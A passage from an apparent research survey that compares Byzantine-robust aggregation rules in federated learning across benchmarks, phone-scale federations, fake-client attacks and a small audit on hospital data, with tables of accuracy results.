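*PoCQ* (2026), which presents a blockchain-based defence, finds the same with four attackers among 20 clients. On non-IID data, plain averaging had the highest accuracy under both ALIE and the Fang attack. The trimmed mean and the median did about as well under those two attacks but lost about nine points under sign flipping. Krum's accuracy averaged 46.0%, compared with 76.8% for PoCQ. The paper attributes Krum's low accuracy to its reliance on one client, since no single client held representative data.

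The plain mean can also outperform a robust rule under label flipping. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports that, at an attack intensity of 40%, MNIST accuracy was 92.9% with the plain mean and about 88% with the geometric median. The paper leaves Krum out of the comparison because one wrong selection can ruin the model.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) is more favourable to the old rules. It covers label flipping, ALIE, the Fang attack, mimic, Min-Max and Min-Sum, with 10% to 40% malicious clients. In one set of results, the median and Krum were the most stable of the existing methods, at about 87% to 90%. Newer methods that try to detect malicious clients each did well against some attacks and badly against others. The paper's own defence beat the median and Krum in all but a few settings.

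### Each rule's standing across the studies

The table compares each rule with plain averaging in the same study. The figures for Li, Ngai and Voigt and for Zhang and colleagues are differences in percentage points, averaged over MNIST and CIFAR-10. The figure for IID data comes first, followed by the figure for non-IID data. Li and colleagues give no comparable averages.

| Rule | Li, Ngai and Voigt | Li and colleagues (Blades) | Zhang and colleagues | Other results |
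|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Not tested | Not tested | +17, +27 | Needs clean server data |
| DnC | Not tested | Among the stronger three | +19, +14 | |
| ClippedClustering | +33, +21 | Strongest with FedAvg | Not tested | Its designers ran both tests |
| SignGuard | Not tested | Among the stronger three | +11, +9 | |
| Coordinate-wise median | +24, +2 | Among the weaker three | +13, +8 | Below the mean under ALIE in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* |
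| Trimmed mean | +24, +6 | Among the weaker three | +2, −1 | Close to the mean under ALIE and Fang in *PoCQ* |
| Geometric median | +22, −6 | Among the weaker three | +4, +3 | Below the mean under label flipping at 40% intensity |
| Centered clipping | −3, +2 | Below the six main rules | +5, +4 | |
| Krum | +27, +3 | Not tested | +4, −5 | Far behind on non-IID data in *PoCQ* |
| Multi-Krum | Not tested | Not tested | +2, 0 | Below the mean under ALIE in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* |
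| Bulyan | Not tested | Not tested | +1, −2 | |
| Bucketing | Not tested | Below the six main rules | −18, −22 | Followed by Krum in Zhang and colleagues' tests |

DnC is the best-supported rule that needs no clean data, since two teams that did not design it found it strong. It is known to fail against ALIE with FedSGD on CIFAR-10, against sign flipping with FedAvg in Blades, and on non-IID data with FedSGD. ClippedClustering leads other rules by larger margins, but only in tests by its own designers.

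Non-IID data weakened the robust rules in all three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested 25 clients under six different attacks at once. Every rule lost accuracy when they sorted more of the data by label and when they raised the number of attackers from six to 12. Krum tends to lose the most because it uses a single client's update, which reflects only that client's data.

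Plain averaging is hard to beat when attackers stay close to the honest updates, because it dilutes the shift they introduce. The same result appears under the ALIE attack in Blades' momentum tests, in the FedTether and PoCQ papers, and in Parsa and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Plain averaging loses this advantage once attackers send large vectors, so these results don't make it a safe choice.

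The studies differ most on Krum's advantage on IID data, which is 27 points in one and four in the other. Two design differences probably explain most of this gap. Zhang and colleagues had 48% malicious clients on MNIST, more than Krum can tolerate, while Li, Ngai and Voigt had 25%. Li, Ngai and Voigt also included two attacks with large vectors among their six. These attacks reduced the plain mean's accuracy to about 10% almost every time, which made every rule that withstood them look better relative to the mean.

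The geometric median does better than the mean on non-IID data in one study and worse in the other, probably because the studies' software computed different things under the same name. Centered clipping ranks low in both, likely because both used a radius that clipped too little. These results are weak evidence until someone retests the geometric median with its original formula and centered clipping with a tuned radius.

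Results for plain averaging differ most under the ALIE attack. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's tests, where five of 20 clients were malicious, ALIE lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 82% to 10% with FedSGD on IID CIFAR-10 data. In Blades, plain averaging still reached 73.5% with 20% malicious clients. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, also with 20%, accuracy averaged over all the defences fell by only 0.3 points. The number of attackers can't explain the gap, because the standard ALIE formula gives similarly small shifts for Li, Ngai and Voigt's federation (0.25 standard deviations) and Zhang and colleagues' (0.16). The models may explain it, since Li, Ngai and Voigt trained a small transformer and the other two teams trained ResNets, but nobody has run the same attack on both models with everything else held fixed.

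## Do the results hold for very large and very small federations?

Most of the tests so far simulate 10 to 100 clients. A real federation of phones can have a billion clients, and an attacker may control only a tiny share of them. A group of hospitals may have four members, so one faulty hospital makes up 25% of the clients. One hospital may also hold more data than all the others combined.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

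Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers had greatly exaggerated the threat to federations of phones. Leading attack papers allowed an attacker to control 25% of clients. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had about a billion installations at the time, so that share would be 250 million phones, which the team priced at about $25 each. The attacker would also have to break into each phone's operating system, avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access might prefer to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

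They therefore set the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only corrupt training data, and at 0.01% for attackers who control the updates. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their price of $25 each. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of actual attacks.

The experiments sampled 25 or 50 clients per round from federations of 1,000 to 34,000. Within these limits, no attack reduced the accuracy of norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean by more than one percentage point on any of three datasets. Even when 1% of clients were attackers, most losses stayed below one point. This is plausible because a sample of 50 contains, on average, one attacker every two rounds.

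The claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is weaker. The paper's introduction reports that attackers with 0.01% of the clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%, while a later section puts the loss at about two points. Both figures use the highest accuracy reached in any round, so they leave out the main damage. Against the plain mean, the attackers multiplied their update by a huge constant, such as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one such client. With 34,000 clients, 50 per round and 500 rounds, the server would select an attacker two or three times during training, and at least once in about 90% of runs. In most runs the first selection would come after round 100, so the reported accuracy mainly reflects how much the model had learned before it was ruined. Plain averaging could be acceptable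 under this attack only if the server noticed the collapse, restored a saved model and excluded the attacker.

Norm bounding prevents the problem with very little computation, since it only has to measure each update's length. If attackers are this rare, accuracy without an attack also matters more than it does in most benchmarks. With 1,000 clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging and norm bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, DnC 86.1%, the geometric median 84.6%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. DnC, which did well in the smaller benchmarks, therefore loses little accuracy here, while Krum loses too much to be usable. Multi-Krum is accurate but needs far more computation, because a production server may sample up to 5,000 clients per round and the rule would have to compute 12.5 million distances between their updates.

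### The StackOverflow test

Khan and colleagues ran a test with ten times as many clients, using the StackOverflow dataset of text from 342,477 users of a programming forum. Each user served as one client. The researchers trained a recurrent network for 1,500 rounds with 50 users per round and plain averaging. The Fang attack did significant damage when 20% of the users, more than 68,000 people, were malicious. It had no effect at low fractions, but the paper gives the upper limit of that range as 5% in one sentence and 2% in the next, so only the lower figure is safe to rely on.

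Even at 2%, there would be about 6,800 attackers, and a sample of 50 users would contain one on average. At least one attacker would take part in about 64% of rounds, or more than 900 of the 1,500. Since attackers were selected this often without damaging a plain mean, they cannot have been sending very large updates. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts each step to the size of recent ones, which may have reduced the effect of a bad round.

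This probably explains why the two studies disagree. Khan and colleagues point out that the plain mean lost accuracy even at 0.01% in the earlier experiments, and they conclude that researchers should use datasets made for federated learning. Attack strength is a more likely cause than the dataset. Their result shows that averaging dilutes a moderate attack when attackers are rare, as it does in small federations, but it doesn't justify leaving out a limit on update length.

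### Fake clients

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% rest on the assumption that an attacker has to take over real phones. Cao and Gong (2022) replied in *MPAF* that an attacker can add fake ones, since one computer can emulate many Android devices. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes the attack as simple, with one person registering several clients that all send similar updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this case, assuming that production systems block fake accounts. They argued that a provider whose system admits millions of them should fix that before deploying federated learning.

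Fake clients have no real data, so they can't estimate the honest updates as ALIE or Min-Max requires. In Cao and Gong's attack they need only the current model w, which the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w'-w),$$

where λ is a large number. The direction stays consistent because the target never changes, so the damage accumulates from round to round.

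In one experiment, fake clients attacked a federation of 1,000 genuine ones. Ten fake clients reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the Purchase shopping records. Scaled random noise did the same, so this result adds nothing to what was known about the weakness of plain averaging. The trimmed mean gave a more informative result. With 100 fake clients, its accuracy on Purchase fell by 32 percentage points, even though the server knew exactly how many clients were fake. Noise and another simple attack lowered it by at most four points. Clipping the updates first did not solve the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, the best clipping threshold gave 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% with neither clipping nor an attack.

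Cao and Gong also object to the reasoning about rare attackers. They write that robustness concerns the worst case, and that if the server selects a compromised client near the end of training, the model has no time to recover.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) tried to settle the dispute by separating kinds of federation. Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The team accepts that nobody can add large numbers of fake clients to well-protected systems such as Gboard or Apple's Siri, but considers it possible in apps built on less secure third-party software. They also describe a hybrid attack in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to fake clients, which can then imitate honest updates.

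To compare costs, they assumed that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one such device in 100 runs the target app. The table shows their results for the coordinate-wise median on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients before the attack, 25 clients per round and 20% malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
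| 1 real, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 real, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Data from one real client made the fake clients almost as harmful as 200 real ones, at about an eightieth of the cost. Norm bounding with a tight limit worked little better when 10% of clients were malicious. Against this defense, the hybrid attack with five real clients lowered accuracy to 44.8%, compared with 41.7% for an attack with 100 real clients.

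But the cost grows with the federation. For 20% of all clients to be fake, an attacker needs one fake client for every four genuine ones. At $1 each, this costs $250 for a federation with 1,000 genuine clients, about $86,000 for one the size of the StackOverflow test, and $250 million for one the size of Gboard. Emulators could lower the price per client, while checks on new devices would raise it. A 20% corruption fraction is therefore a reasonable test for a small app that lets anyone join, but a very pessimistic one for Gboard.

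### When attackers outnumber honest clients in a sample

Even when attackers are a minority overall, they can form a majority of a small sample. Allouah and colleagues illustrate this with a server that samples one client per round. It avoids all the attackers for T rounds with probability (1 − f/n)^T, which for 1% attackers and 500 rounds is less than 1%. For larger samples, they prove that the number of attackers stays at or below f̂ in every round, with probability at least p, if the sample size n̂ satisfies

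$$\hat n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat f/\hat n,\; f/n)},\qquad D(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

D measures how far the tolerated share of attackers lies above their true share, and a larger gap allows a smaller sample. Suppose training takes 1,500 rounds and the goal is a 99% chance that attackers never make up half of a sample. By this formula, nine clients per round are enough if 1% of the federation is malicious, 27 at 10%, 57 at 20% and about 600 at 40%. Attackers are therefore unlikely to form a majority in federations that sample 50 or more clients, unless their share of the federation is large.

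The guarantee is weaker because f̂, the number of attackers the rule must tolerate, is far larger than the number usually sampled. With 57 clients per round and 20% of all clients malicious, f̂ would be 28, although the average sample contains about 11 malicious clients.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, offer a way to keep samples small. The server stores the last momentum vector from every client. In each round it updates the vectors of the sampled clients, shrinks the old ones slightly so that outdated information fades, and applies the robust rule to all n vectors. The attackers' share in the aggregation is then always f/n, whichever clients the server samples. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20% Byzantine clients and 10% of clients taking part per round, existing methods failed and this method had the best accuracy.

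The method fits federations in which every client takes part fairly often, so it would not suit the largest ones. If 50 of 342,477 clients were selected each round, about four fifths would never be selected in 1,500 rounds, and most of the stored vectors would still be at their starting value of zero. Their coordinate-wise median would then also be zero, and the model wouldn't learn.

### One attacker can be enough for a targeted attack

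The argument from rarity applies only to untargeted attacks. A targeted attack needs to change the model's answer on only a few inputs. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* studies a single malicious client, which, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues' summary, could make a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a chosen example every time. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) shows that one participant can replace the shared model with a backdoored version. A federation with good reason to expect very few attackers may therefore still need protection, but tests of untargeted attacks can't show which rule would provide it.

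### Federations of four to six hospitals

Federations of companies or hospitals have few members, so even one faulty member makes the corruption fraction large (17% in a group of six). Shejwalkar and colleagues call deliberate attacks on the updates impractical in this setting, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. But a client can also be Byzantine by accident, and Malkani lists faulty hardware, badly calibrated scanners and miscoded diagnoses as causes.

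A November 2026 audit is the most detailed test of robust rules on real hospital data. It used three datasets from FLamby, a collection of medical data that keeps the original division between institutions.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 4 hospitals | 6 regions | 6 centres |
| Largest share of training data | 40.9% | 28.6% | 53.4% |
| Smallest share | 6.2% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
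| Model | Logistic regression | Linear survival model | Linear classifier on fixed image features |
| Score | Accuracy | C-index | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. The study tested eight rules, including plain averaging, with and without weighting by the amount of data. Each member and each pair of members took a turn as the attacker. It included 54,214 training runs, with 20 random seeds in most settings.

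### How the study chose its settings

Malkani fixed his tuning rules in advance and stored them with dates, so readers can check that he did not adjust them to favour a particular result. He set aside 10% of the training data for validation and never used the test data to choose settings. Under his rules, he used the largest learning rate at which no run collapsed, and the earliest stopping round after which validation scores stayed within half a point of their final level. He set the radius for centered clipping to the median distance of the honest updates from the previous aggregate, unless another value was clearly better on validation data.

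He reports two changes he had to make to the plan. Two divisions of the cancer data failed at every learning rate, so he stopped counting those failures against any rate. On the skin data, the selection rule gave a learning rate of 0.3, at which the scores never levelled off, so he switched to the published rate of 0.01. Neither change singles out a robust rule. The procedure may still favour centered clipping, the only rule whose own parameter he tuned. He tuned it for accuracy without an attack.

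### Which rules are left?

The table shows what the client-count conditions leave when the server wants to tolerate f Byzantine members.

| Rule | 4 members, f = 1 | 6 members, f = 1 | 6 members, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Trimmed mean | Same as the median | Valid | Same as the median |
| Geometric median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Centered clipping | Valid | Valid | Valid |
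| Krum, Multi-Krum | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The trimmed mean equals the median here, because removing one value from each end of four, or two from each end of six, leaves the middle two. No rule can tolerate two Byzantine members out of four. Bucketing doesn't help either, because it is impossible in two of the three cases and leaves only three buckets in the other.

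A federation of six members with one attacker satisfies Krum's formal condition, but Krum performed badly even when every member was honest. On the skin data it reached 23.2%, compared with 49.6% for plain averaging. On the cancer data its C-index was 69.0, compared with 82.0 for plain averaging, and it selected the smallest region, Canada, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would imply.

### When one hospital holds more than half the data

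Federations often weight each hospital's update by its number of patients, since updates from larger hospitals are usually more reliable. In Malkani's tests without an attack, weighting raised the score of plain averaging by 3.4 points on the heart data, 0.6 on the cancer data and 5.2 on the skin data.

Weighting centres by their number of images can remove a robust rule's protection. A weighted median sorts the values in a coordinate and returns the one at which the accumulated weight reaches half. One of the six skin centres holds 53.4% of the images, so the values below and above its own always carry less than half the weight, and the median is always that centre's value. The weighted geometric median also returns the largest centre's update, because the other five centres together have less weight. Under both rules, the other five updates have no effect on the result, even when all six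 centres are honest.

The overall score can hide poor accuracy at individual centres. Without an attack, the weighted median scored 48.9% on the skin data, higher than the unweighted median's 44.3%. But its accuracy at the second-largest centre was only 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation. When the largest centre attacked, the weighted median's score fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

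Weighted centered clipping still takes the smaller centres into account when all are honest, but it also fails if the largest one attacks, because that centre outweighs the other five combined in every step. Weighting can increase the damage even when the attacker holds less than half of the data. On the cancer data, where the largest region holds 28.6%, weighting inside the robust rule multiplied the damage from that region's attacks by 1.6 to 2.2.

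It is safer to select or trim by client count first and apply the weights only to what remains. When the largest skin centre attacked, the attack itself lowered the score of the weighted trimmed mean, which follows this order, by 3.0 points, compared with 25.1 for the weighted median.

All of this assumes that hospitals report honestly how much data they have. The smallest skin centre has 351 training images, and the other five have 18,246 between them. If the smallest centre claimed to have 18,247, it would hold more than half the total weight and so control the weighted median.

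### Missing data or attack damage?

When the largest hospital in a federation turns Byzantine, the federation receives a harmful update and loses the honest one that hospital would have sent. No aggregation rule can recover the missing data, so anyone who only compares accuracy before and after the attack may blame the rule for a loss it could not prevent.

Malkani separates the two with a third run, the leave-out control, in which the attacking hospital is simply absent. With M as the score over the same honest hospitals in all three runs,

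$$M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{clean}}=\underbrace{\big(M_{\text{control}}-M_{\text{clean}}\big)}_{\text{missing honest data}}+\underbrace{\big(M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{control}}\big)}_{\text{attack damage}}.$$

In the control run, the absent hospital draws its random numbers as usual but does not train. The other hospitals therefore process the same batches in the same order in both runs, so chance adds little to the difference between them. He left ALIE out of this comparison because his version of the attack builds its vector partly from the attacker's own honest update, which restores some of the missing contribution.

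For the unweighted median on the skin data, with the largest centre attacking, the control run scored 7.5 points lower than the clean run, and the attacked run scored another 3.8 points lower. About two thirds of the 11.3-point drop came from losing that centre's honest data. The next table splits the loss in the same way for several unweighted rules. The first number in each cell is the points lost when the largest member is absent, and the second is the further points lost when it attacks. Negative numbers are gains.

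| Rule | Skin lesions | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.6, 8.5 | 8.2, 7.2 | 3.8, 18.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.5, 3.8 | 19.1, −0.3 | 4.4, 3.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1, 2.3 | 19.1, −0.3 | 2.6, 4.7 |
| Geometric median | 7.7, 3.3 | 15.0, 1.4 | 6.2, 6.9 |
| Centered clipping | 10.4, 2.9 | 19.0, 1.2 | 3.7, 8.7 |

The rules clearly limit attack damage, but the loss from removing a hospital depends on the rule as well as on the missing data. Without its largest hospital, the heart federation lost 8.2 points under plain averaging and 19.1 under the median. With three hospitals left, the median ignores the highest and lowest value in every coordinate, so part of the 19.1 points comes from using the median in such a small group. The losses from the missing hospital and the attack add up to 15.4 points for plain averaging and 18.8 for the median.

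On the heart data, which has four hospitals, the unweighted robust rules offered almost no benefit. Averaged over all attackers and attacks, they ended at 64.1% to 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for unweighted averaging. They did help on the other two datasets, where they kept the average loss to between 1.5 and 5.5 points, compared with about nine for plain averaging.

### Which hospitals pay for robustness?

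In a federation this small, the honest updates that a robust rule discounts come from identifiable hospitals. On the heart data, the hospital that lost influence was the smallest one, in Switzerland, which had 30 training patients. The unweighted median gave it about half of an equal share of influence.

On the skin data, the largest centre's updates were the most distant, and it received about half of an equal share of the weight. The smallest centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median, while the score over all images fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. Robust rules can hurt or favour small members, so a federation has to measure the effect on each hospital.

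An attack can also harm one hospital while barely changing the average. ALIE fixed at one standard deviation was the mildest attack on average on the heart data, yet it lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points under median aggregation, compared with 0.3 under plain averaging.

### The result for centered clipping

Malkani recommends unweighted centered clipping as the best compromise. Without an attack, it scored within 0.2 points of unweighted averaging on the cancer and skin data and 2.5 points higher on the heart data. An attack by the largest hospital lowered the rule's score by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data. On the cancer data the score fell by 8.7 points, more than for any other unweighted robust rule he tested there.

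Centered clipping did much better here than in the large benchmarks. The radius fitted to each dataset was 0.03 for two of them and 1 for the third. These results support the view that the earlier rankings were based on a badly chosen radius. They don't show that centered clipping would beat DnC or NNM, which the audit leaves out.

The study has one author, and nobody has yet repeated it. All three models are linear or logistic, and the image features for the skin data were fixed in advance, so the results may not carry over to hospitals that train a whole neural network. The cancer test data include only 32 deaths, three of them in Canada and Europe combined, so the results for those two regions are unreliable. None of the attacks adapts to the rule in use. An attack tailored to centered clipping has defeated a simplified version of the rule on image data, and it could do more harm than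 the fixed attacks did here.
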